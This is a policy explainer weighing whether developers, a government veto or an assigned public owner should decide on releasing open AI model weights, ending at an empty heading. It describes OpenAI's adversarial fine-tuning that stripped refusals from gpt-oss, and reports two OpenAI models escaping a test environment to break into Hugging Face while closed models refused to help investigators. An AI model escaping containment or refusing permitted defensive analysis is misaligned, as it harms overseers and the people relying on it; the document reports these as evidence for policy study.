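# Who should decide when a nation's AI model weights are released: the developers or an owner assigned by government

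## What it means to release model weights, and why the choice can be a national one

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and together they determine its output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model. The developer that trained the model can keep the weights on its own servers or publish them for anyone to download. Developers usually make that choice now, but who should make it has become a question of public policy because companies, universities and government agencies build on downloadable models, and most of the capable ones come from China. Some people would leave the choice with developers, others would let the government test or block proposed releases, and a third group would make a public body responsible for delivering open models to a timetable.

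### Closed, open-weight and open source

With a closed model, users type into a website or send requests through a programming interface, and only the answers leave the developer's servers. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or correct a fault. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. A 2024 report on such models by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes what changes once the weights are public.

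Users can customise the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language the original data lacked. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank can work on confidential records without sending them to anyone. The developer can no longer control or see what users do with the model.

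A developer who publishes weights cannot limit them to good uses. Fine-tuning that adds a language can also remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and the privacy that protects a hospital's patients also hides an attacker.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although many people use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition of open-source AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few well-known models qualify. Lawfare pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.2 does not, because its licence excludes any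 company with more than 700 million monthly users.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of release that runs from models nobody outside the company can access, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights alone and finally to weights, data and code without restrictions. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) instead divide openness by component: computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Weights matter most for the question of who decides, because they contain the result of the training. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a person who downloads the weights gets the result without repeating that spending.

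### Why nobody can recall a release

A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers post most open models, can take a file down but can't delete the copies people have already made. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users. NTIA notes that BitTorrent's designers built it to avoid control by any one party.

Bengio and colleagues still consider taking a file down a significant barrier to casual misuse, though not to a determined attacker. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be bound by a legal order. A small model on a laptop has no such operator. Faults are also harder to repair in open-weight models. The host of a closed model can correct it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better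 version and hope that people switch.

Thirty-two companies and industry organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, issued a joint statement in July 2026 asking US policymakers to support open weights. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but argued that the benefits justify the risk. A developer therefore cannot undo a mistaken release, though it can correct a mistaken decision to withhold a model by publishing it a month later.

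### The parts of the decision

Releasing model weights involves several choices: whether to publish at all, which model to publish, when, under what licence and after which tests. Different people could make these choices.

When OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, it chose the models, the date and the tests, and it judged the results itself. The company had published no open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In July 2025, about a week before a planned release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch for more safety tests and gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August, but kept GPT-5's weights private and offered that model only through its own interface. Its testing included fine-tuning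 the open models for harmful tasks, as an attacker might. Bengio and colleagues write that OpenAI reported the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

A developer can release a model in stages, giving access to successively larger groups so that problems can surface while it can still stop the release. It cannot undo the last stage, which is publishing the weights. A licence can restrict how people use the weights, but NTIA observes that such restrictions can be hard to enforce, and they presumably deter companies more than criminals.

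A rule about who decides could therefore divide the decision between the government and the developer. The government might set the tests and let the developer choose the release date, or set the date and let the developer choose which model to release.

### What the US government has said

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, the Trump administration set a national goal: "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values." It argued that startups can use open models without depending on one supplier, organisations can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also saw "geostrategic value" in open models because they could become global standards in business and research.

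The same paragraph then places the decision in private hands. "Whether and how to release an open or closed model", in the White House's words, is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the federal government's part is to "create a supportive environment for open models." Five recommended actions follow:

- improve the financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy large amounts without long contracts;
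- work with technology companies to widen researchers' access to computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme of the National Science Foundation;
- prepare that pilot to become a lasting operation;
- publish a new national strategic plan for AI research and development;
- bring interested parties together, through NTIA, to promote the use of open models by small and medium-sized businesses.

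These measures might make open models cheaper to build or more popular once they exist, but they don't oblige anybody to publish one. The plan also sets no date or standard of capability for judging whether the country has the "leading open models" it is supposed to have. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who had helped write the research institute Ai2's official comment on the plan, welcomed it but noticed the gap. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research in the U.S.*, he wrote that government can mostly stay out of the way if the leading laboratories are going to publish strong models, but that otherwise someone has to invest in organisations without the same commercial conflicts.

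Later policy has not filled the gap. The national security technology strategy of August 2026 names 15 critical areas. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) reports that the strategy's 24 pages never mention open weights. The omission may mean little, because the strategy calls its lists illustrative and promises more detailed plans for each technology.

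The choice can be a national one because developers in other countries are already releasing their weights. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) counts most of the capable open-weight models as Chinese, and cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the cyber capabilities of leading open models trail those of the best closed ones by only four to seven months. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, according to a figure from the policy analyst Michael Schiffer, repeated by The Next Web. If American companies release no weights, American startups and universities will still have open models to use, but many will be Chinese. Open release also has support from China's top leadership. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's call in July 2026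 to "encourage open source and openness", but warns against reading it in isolation, since Xi's next point was the need for security and control.

### Stopping a release and making one happen

A government that wants a say in releases could take on either of two roles, which debates about "oversight of open models" often treat as one. It could act as a public check, with the power to test, delay or forbid a release that a developer has proposed. Or it could assign an owner, a named public or quasi-public body with a duty to produce open-weight models and answer for each decision to publish or withhold them.

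The difference between an assigned owner and an agency with the power to stop releases is clearest when no one proposes a release. If no American developer proposed to publish a strong model for two years, the agency would have nothing to examine and would have done nothing wrong, but the owner would have failed at its job, and Congress could ask it why.

The two roles also require different resources. Stopping a release takes skilled testers and legal authority, while delivering one takes computing power, data, engineers and enough money to train a model or pay someone else to train it. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes vetting that falls under the power to stop a release. The Energy Department's open-model programme falls under the duty to deliver one. A country could provide for both roles or for neither, and the Action Plan provides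 for neither.

### How private and national interest come apart

A small model shows why the distinction matters. Let *b* be the developer's own gain from publishing a model. It can be negative, because a company that sells access to a model may lose customers when it gives the weights away. Let *H* be the expected harm to the country from the release, and *a* the share of that harm that falls on the developer, through lawsuits or lost reputation, say. Let *B* be the total benefit to the country, with the developer's own gain or loss counted in. Then:

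- the developer publishes if *b* − *aH* is greater than zero;
- the country gains if *B* − *H* is greater than zero.

The numbers in the two cases below are illustrative and do not estimate any real model.

| | *b* | *B* | *H* | *a* | Developer's result | Country's result if released | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | −10 | 100 | 30 | 0.1 | −10 − 3 = −13 | 100 − 30 = 70 | Withheld; the country forgoes 70 |
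| Case 2 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 0.1 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 100 = −60 | Released; the country loses 60 |

In both cases the developer acts sensibly in its own interest, but it ignores the benefits to other people, *B* − *b*, and the harm they suffer, (1 − *a*)*H*. It overlooks 110 of benefit and 27 of harm in the first case, which makes it too cautious, and 20 of benefit and 90 of harm in the second, which makes it too bold. Bengio and colleagues give some support for the assumption that *a* is well below one. They write that developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks, and that it is unclear who should be held responsible when somebody modifies an open model to do harm.

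The two cases also need different remedies. A government veto would prevent the loss in Case 2, as would a liability rule that made the developer bear more than a fifth of the harm, since *b* − *aH* turns negative once *a* passes 0.2. Neither would help in Case 1, because the government cannot veto a release that nobody has proposed, and even a complete exemption from liability (*a* = 0) would leave the developer 10 worse off for publishing. Getting that model released would require a payment of more than 13, or a different organisation with a different *b*. How often each case occurs is an empirical question, and people who disagree about who should decide tend to have different cases in mind.

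### Marginal risk

The model depends on how one measures *H*. A person can misuse an open model to write a phishing email, but could also use an older open model, a closed one or no AI at all. The usual approach is to count only marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the same model would pose with its weights closed, greater than the risk from less capable AI and other technologies such as search engines, and beyond what open models already in circulation allow.

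Benefits should also be counted at the margin, and NTIA defines marginal benefits in parallel with marginal risks. If a Chinese model of equal ability is already free to download, an American release adds little new danger but also less new benefit, so the case for it rests more on factors like trust in where the model came from. An advocate who discounts *H* for existing models but leaves *B* at its full value overstates the net benefit of release.

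The measure can miss a gradual rise in harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable on its own. If ten successive releases each add 3 units of harm, the total is 30, but a reviewer who compares each model only with the previous one never sees an increase of more than 3. NTIA similarly argues that the existence of one unsafe model is no reason to distribute another.

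It also concedes that marginal risk is difficult to assess in advance. Most research examines models that are already out, so evidence that would have justified holding a model back may arrive only after its release. Because nobody can undo a release, testing beforehand has value even when it delays a good model. Suppose that *B* is 40 and that *H* will turn out to be either 10 or 90, with even odds. Publishing at once leaves the country 10 worse off on average. If a test reveals *H* first, the country can publish only when *H* is 10, gaining 30 half the time, or 15 on average. The test is worth running as long as its drawbacks, including the usefulness the model loses during the delay, total less than 15.

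## The case for leaving the decision to developers

Developers now run the tests before a release and judge the results, and much of the industry wants to keep it that way. Supporters argue that the developer knows its model best and that whoever controls a choice should answer for it. They add that a country with many independent releasers has no single point of failure, that officials have stronger reasons to delay a model than to approve one, and that restrictions at home would push users towards foreign models. Several supporters would let the government block a dangerous release, but only if it proved the danger first.

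### The industry letter of July 2026

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement hosted by Microsoft, began with 32 signers in July 2026. It had more than 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition. The signers include chip makers, cloud companies, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, non-profits such as Mozilla and EleutherAI, and start-ups that train open models. OpenAI and Google signed even though they keep their strongest models closed, but Anthropic did not sign.

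The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the law not to restrict distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and to deal separately with unlawful copying of closed models.

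The signers call restrictions "premature", which leaves room for them later, but they do not say what evidence would justify them. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but harms from open weights may be demonstrated only after thousands of people have copies.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold. OpenAI's signature doesn't fit that pattern well, but the letter doesn't oblige signers to publish anything. Commercial interest doesn't refute the signers' arguments, or those of closed developers who favour restrictions. But it makes the 270 signatures weak evidence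 about the balance of risk and benefit, because many signers would profit from more open models and would bear little of the harm if one went wrong.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for makers of business software, appealed to lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits across industries, including lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A company that builds products on other people's models cares about access and price, and may not mind who approves a release. The alliance isn't asking for unlimited discretion, since it recommended narrow safeguards for frontier models that pose national security risks in a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee (BSA, 2026).

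The federal government once reached a similar position through more cautious reasoning. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to study open weights, and NTIA received 332 public comments. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to determine whether restrictions were warranted, or to rule them out in the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and restrict access or take other measures if the risks grew. The evidence would include how long open models took to match closed ones.

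That advice is now out of date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and NTIA had warned that its findings offered little insight into future releases. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. If open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months in cyber capability, the July 2024 conclusions apply to much safer models than those developers can publish today.

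### What a developer can find out

A developer has the training data, the training methods and earlier versions of its model. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two 2025 open models, show how these help a developer assess the model's risks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker.

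Earlier developers had usually measured how often the released model refused dangerous requests. That measure is of little use for an open model, because anyone can train the refusals away. The OpenAI team therefore imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. The team then trained the model further themselves, as that adversary would.

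They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Next they tried to make it as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it to browse the web, answer specialist questions, and find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into a system to find a hidden string. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, "High" means being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

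| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Altered gpt-oss against o3 | One point higher on one of four main tests, lower on the other three | Lower on every test |
| Altered gpt-oss against other open models | Generally the most capable, though often by a small margin | No comparison |
| What it could not do | Match expert humans at finding faults in protocols | Break into any of five simulated networks unaided |

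The cybersecurity training barely helped. Most failures had general causes, such as running out of time or giving up on a good approach, and web browsing produced useful information on only 4% of attempts. The biology results were more worrying. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested the altered model and found that it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model.

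OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model fell short of "High". The company also decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how much this second conclusion depended on what rivals had already released. Testers first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added two stronger Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out partway through the process. By OpenAI's account, those models were capable enough that gpt-oss no longer advanced the frontier.

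Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they had little training data and used simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. But they did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Like Bengio and colleagues, they warn that looking only at marginal risk can hide a gradual rise in danger.

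An outside agency would have struggled to run these tests without OpenAI's help. The researchers used the company's most effective training techniques, its private datasets and, for biology, a version of o3 with its refusals removed. Anyone who wants to give the decision to a government-assigned owner has to explain how that owner would get the same resources.

External reviewers still improved OpenAI's work. After seeing its methods, they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 of the recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine of those. According to METR (2025), one result was a corrected version of a biology test that had overestimated performance. A developer's knowledge of its model is therefore a good reason to involve it in testing, but a weaker reason to let it assess its own results.

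METR's account also shows how little the reviewers could judge. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its statement before publication. METR made one material edit at the company's request but kept its conclusions. Above all, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High" and did not get them. OpenAI said it had registered biology thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. The public can therefore read a detailed account of the tests but does not know what score would have stopped the release.

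### Releasing in stages

Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how a developer might approach stronger models. It argues that a safe release depends on conditions outside the model as well as on the model itself. For example, the same weights do less damage if software makers have already patched their systems.

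The company would therefore widen access step by step:

- trusted defenders use the model through a monitored service, so that they can find and repair weaknesses early;
- vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers to build tools that detect or block attacks;
- vetted safety researchers study its inner workings;
- the public uses a monitored version, which shows what kinds of misuse to expect;
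- the developer publishes the weights.

The company would move to the next stage of release only when the evidence supported it, and it might never publish the weights. A model held back today might become safe to publish later, once defences against misuse have improved enough.

For Inkling and a smaller related model, the company ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions that complied with harmful requests. None of this work revealed dangerous abilities beyond those of existing open models, so the company published the weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's full weights were already on Hugging Face at its debut. The longer sequence is therefore mostly a plan for more capable models, and nobody has yet seen the company hold a model at an intermediate stage because the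 evidence was poor.

Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should stop the process. It says it will publish a fuller framework. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed its rule, which is also a problem with OpenAI's tests. In his note *Inkling*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) also found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

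The company also has a commercial reason to keep models at the fine-tuning stage of its staged path, because its paid service, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune models on its servers. The company may still be right that such services capture most of the benefits of openness at lower risk.

### Who answers for the harm

In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), the founder of Drupal, a widely used program for building websites, argues that the parties who share control over an open-weight model should each answer for their own choices. The developer decides how to train the model and whether to publish it, a hosting site decides which checks to run on the files, and a company that builds a product decides whether the model can, say, delete a customer's database without human approval. Similarly, the Drupal project answers for how it handles security flaws but not for a fraudulent site that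 somebody builds with its code.

He used to favour a regulator like the one that approves drugs, but changed his mind because a drug has a few intended uses and a general-purpose model has many. He thinks cars are a better comparison: manufacturers certify that vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and bars can lose their licences for serving the wrong customer. He thinks a government should block publication only in exceptional cases, with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, though he thought one would eventually appear.

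On this principle, the developer should answer for publishing the weights, since it alone controls that decision. Making it do so is difficult because product builders and users control what happens after the release, and a court may find it hard to trace an injury back to it. In the earlier model, the argument works if the developer's share of the harm, *a*, is large. Bengio and colleagues found that developers bear only part of the potential harm, which suggests that *a* is not large.

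Supporters of developer discretion could fix this by accepting more liability, but some resist it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, objects to efforts in California, New York and other states to hold developers liable for what third parties do with their models. It argues that such rules are vague and fall hardest on open developers, who cannot monitor or withdraw a model after release. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but a developer that decides alone and pays for little of the damage has a weak incentive to decide well, as in Case 2.

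Voluntary safety policies might supply some of the missing discipline. Many large developers have promised to restrict a model if it crosses a stated danger threshold. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that these policies remain largely untested and may not hold under pressure. Zhang also finds that developers often don't state their assumptions about the attacker, which makes it hard to compare companies' reassuring results.

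### Many releasers or one gatekeeper

The signers of the July letter warn that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Brookings' August 2026 commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* gives an example. In July two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first asked closed models to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safety rules treated analysing an attack much like launching one. The investigators then used an open-weight model, which helped them work out what had happened.

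The open model they used was Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai. The episode is good evidence that defenders benefit from access to open models. It is weaker evidence for leaving release decisions to American developers, since the model came from a Chinese company.

Independent decisions by developers also protect better against wrongly withholding a useful model than against wrongly releasing a dangerous one. Suppose that ten developers hold similar models and judge them separately. If the models are useful and safe, and each developer has a 50% chance of wrongly withholding its own, the chance that all ten do so is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But if the models are dangerous, a single release is enough to cause a mistake that nobody can undo. If each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking its own model safe, the chance that at least one publishes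 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Even the protection against excessive caution disappears if the developers share a motive for withholding. Ten companies that all sell access to their leading models, for example, would not be making independent decisions about whether to release them. The commentary in AI Frontiers, which favours openness, describes OpenAI and Meta as converging on an unspoken rule of publishing models that trail the frontier and keeping the best ones closed.

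### Why officials might delay

An official who approves a harmful model may face a hearing and lose their job, but one who delays a good model will hear few complaints, because the people who would have built something with it don't know what they missed. Suppose an official feels half of any harm from a release but only a twentieth of its benefits. If a model has a national benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 30, the official would weigh a benefit of 5 against a harm of 15. If the developer wanted to publish the model, the official would block it, even though the country would gain 70 from its release.

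Weak tests make the problem worse. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. An official who requires proof of safety might therefore never approve a release. AI Frontiers' commentary would permit powerful open models unless the government can show, with confident evidence, an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

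However, Krueger's point also applies to developers, because tests that cannot establish safety for an agency cannot establish it for a company with a launch date to meet. The incentive argument also depends on giving officials an open-ended veto. The same AI Frontiers commentary accepts that the law could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside tests, share the results with the government and write down their reasons for releasing. Officials would then learn about a dangerous model in advance without having to approve every release.

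### Users who can go elsewhere

Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* that the July letter warned restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems. Brookings' commentary compares such rules with America's high tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles. It says the tariffs left American buyers with higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers came to dominate markets abroad. If American companies are barred from publishing strong open models, people in other countries will use Chinese ones, and a rule against Chinese models in America would not stop them.

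This argument is strongest when a foreign model of equal ability is already available, because a ban on releasing the American one prevents little harm. It is weaker when the American model is ahead of every open rival, because blocking publication would keep some capability from attackers until a rival caught up. That might take only months, but defenders can use the time. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could prepare before the public got the model.

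The argument also counts against developers who keep their models closed, which its supporters may not want. A startup that cannot find a good American open model will turn to a Chinese one, whether a regulator blocked the American model or its developer chose to keep it closed. If losing those users harms the country, a developer's refusal to publish does the same harm, and leaving the decision to developers offers no remedy.

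### Whether publishing weights is speech

Some supporters believe that the US Constitution already protects the developer's choice to publish. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, especially its power to require permission before publication. The argument that this protection covers model weights goes back to disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts those disputes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* but rejects the argument.

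Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department refused him the licence that export rules required. He sued and won. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code was protected even though it could run on a computer. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing, so the opinion has no legal force. Other courts still adopted its reasoning. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that encryption source code was protected, and the Second Circuit extended protection to a program for unlocking DVDs in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).

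Rozenshtein argues that these cases do not apply to weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read. People publish them mainly so that computers can run them. The Ninth Circuit had limited its opinion to source code and declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes, and Rozenshtein thinks weights are more like object code than source code. He also argues that weights do not count as speech just because they contain information. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a padlock is not speech even though the padlock is the best possible explanation of how it works.

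Researchers might answer that they do learn from weights, using other programs to analyse them. Thinking Machines points out that scientists had to study open weights directly to discover that a model's refusals are shallow and that a single change to its internal workings can remove them. Rozenshtein considers a version of this argument, that weights are scientific data, and answers that their main use is still to make a computer do something. He allows exceptions where a restriction prevents people from using a model at all, which might violate their rights, or where somebody publishes weights as a protest against regulation. The government could still win against the protester if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

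In *Corley*, the court agreed that the DVD program was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A rule against publishing models that help people build weapons might be upheld for the same reason, even if weights are speech.

Another theory is that the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* describes how critics used this theory against SB 1047, a California bill that would have forbidden releasing a frontier model that could easily be led to give instructions for a biological weapon. The critics argued that the state could not ban a model because of the answers it might give. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends protection for AI outputs. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues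 that AI has no rights of its own because it is not human, but that restrictions on it may affect the rights of people who speak through it or read its output. He distinguishes rules that target a viewpoint, rules that target a subject, and rules that ignore content. Under these distinctions, a ban on models that produce unwelcome political opinions would be much harder to defend than a security requirement for all large models.

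Some people who favour First Amendment protection want a better argument than the 1990s one that code is speech. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who urged lawyers to move past that slogan and find cases that show why creating, distributing and using frontier AI is expression. For now, a developer that uses the First Amendment to challenge a release ban needs courts to extend the 1990s cases, which they may not do.

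### Why forcing a release is different

A government that wanted open models might order a developer to publish one. The developer could object that the order compels speech, which the First Amendment also restricts. That objection, like a First Amendment challenge to a ban on release, would be much weaker if weights are mainly instructions to a machine, as Rozenshtein believes, rather than speech. A duty to explain a release decision in writing could face a challenge whether or not weights are speech. In a presentation to Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) cited *NetChoice v. Bonta* to support the point that courts often reject laws that compel subjective or overly burdensome disclosures.

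Orders to withhold weights and orders to publish them differ more sharply under property law. A developer barred from publishing its weights still owns them and can sell access to the model, but one forced to publish permanently loses its exclusive hold on them, because any competitor can then offer the same model. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets, and confidential weights are a strong candidate for it. Compensation might exceed the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop, since the developer could also claim the value of expected sales.

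The government would avoid most of this litigation by reaching an agreement before training begins. A developer that accepts public money or computing power in return for publishing the finished weights has consented to the release, and both sides know the compensation in advance.

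## The case for letting developers decide subject to a public check

Under a public check, developers would still propose releases, but a government body could test each model first and delay or forbid its publication. Supporters argue that other people bear most of the harm from a bad release and that nobody can take the weights back, so someone besides the developer should be able to block it. The United States has built part of such a check since June 2026. Federal agencies now review the strongest closed models before release under an officially voluntary arrangement, and the Commerce Department has once forced a company to withdraw two models. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the review.

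### Why the developer should not have the only say

A developer can pay damages only up to what it owns, which might cover an attack on a hospital but not a pandemic. In Case 2, a developer gained from a release that hurt the country. Greater liability would correct that incentive only if the developer could pay for the harm. Beyond that point, the threat of a lawsuit adds no further deterrence, and only a refusal before publication can prevent the loss.

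How much this matters depends on whether a model could contribute to harm on that scale. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, set out its concerns in a July 2026 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. If attack is that much faster than defence, giving both sides the same open model favours the attacker.

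The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the main obstacles to such an attack lie outside the model. An attacker also needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and suppliers can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences. Closed models can provide much of the same text. These obstacles lower the expected harm and are a good reason not to treat every open model as a weapon. But a particular model might still help an attacker overcome some of them, and a test before release would be designed to detect this.

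### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful, well-meaning developers can produce a bad outcome if there are enough of them. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg illustrate the problem with a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. When any member of a group can act alone, the result depends on whoever is most optimistic about acting, and in a large group that person has probably overestimated the benefits.

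Suppose eight developers each hold a model too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe. The chance that all eight judge correctly is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 57%. Now suppose one country can veto releases by the three developers on its territory and never makes a mistake. The other five are abroad, and the chance that at least one of them publishes is still 41%. A real reviewer would make mistakes too, so the table also shows the results for a reviewer that wrongly approves a tenth of the dangerous models it sees.

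| Who faces a veto | Calculation | Chance of at least one wrongful release |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 − 0.9⁸ | 57% |
| Three domestic developers, perfect reviewer | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41% |
| Three domestic developers, reviewer misses one in ten | 1 − (0.99³ × 0.9⁵) | 43% |
| All eight developers, reviewer misses one in ten | 1 − 0.99⁸ | 8% |

On these numbers, how many developers the veto covers matters far more than how good the reviewer is. Perfecting the national reviewer lowers the risk by about two percentage points, while extending the flawed reviewer's veto to all eight developers lowers it by 35. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to be effective, and writes that even the Chinese government would need to take part.

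The calculation depends on developers making their mistakes independently. If all eight relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be wrong together. The chance of a wrongful release would then fall towards 10%, but a mistake would mean eight dangerous models were released instead of one or two. A reviewer who used the same test would approve them all, so a public check is most useful when its tests differ from the developers'.

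It also treats a foreign release as equal to a domestic one, although a veto on a leading American model gives defenders time until someone abroad catches up. Hedlin cites a lag of four to seven months, which suggests this time could be useful. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), however, reports two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones. If those are right, a veto on American models gives defenders almost no time in cybersecurity, though it might still give them some in biology.

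Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members of such a group become less willing to act alone, for instance by deferring to the majority. They give the same advice to anyone who can block an action alone, because the curse also applies to vetoes. If a good model needed approval from each of five agencies, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one would block it would again be 41%. A government that wants a check without long delays should give the decision to one body and let the others advise it.

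### What supporters propose

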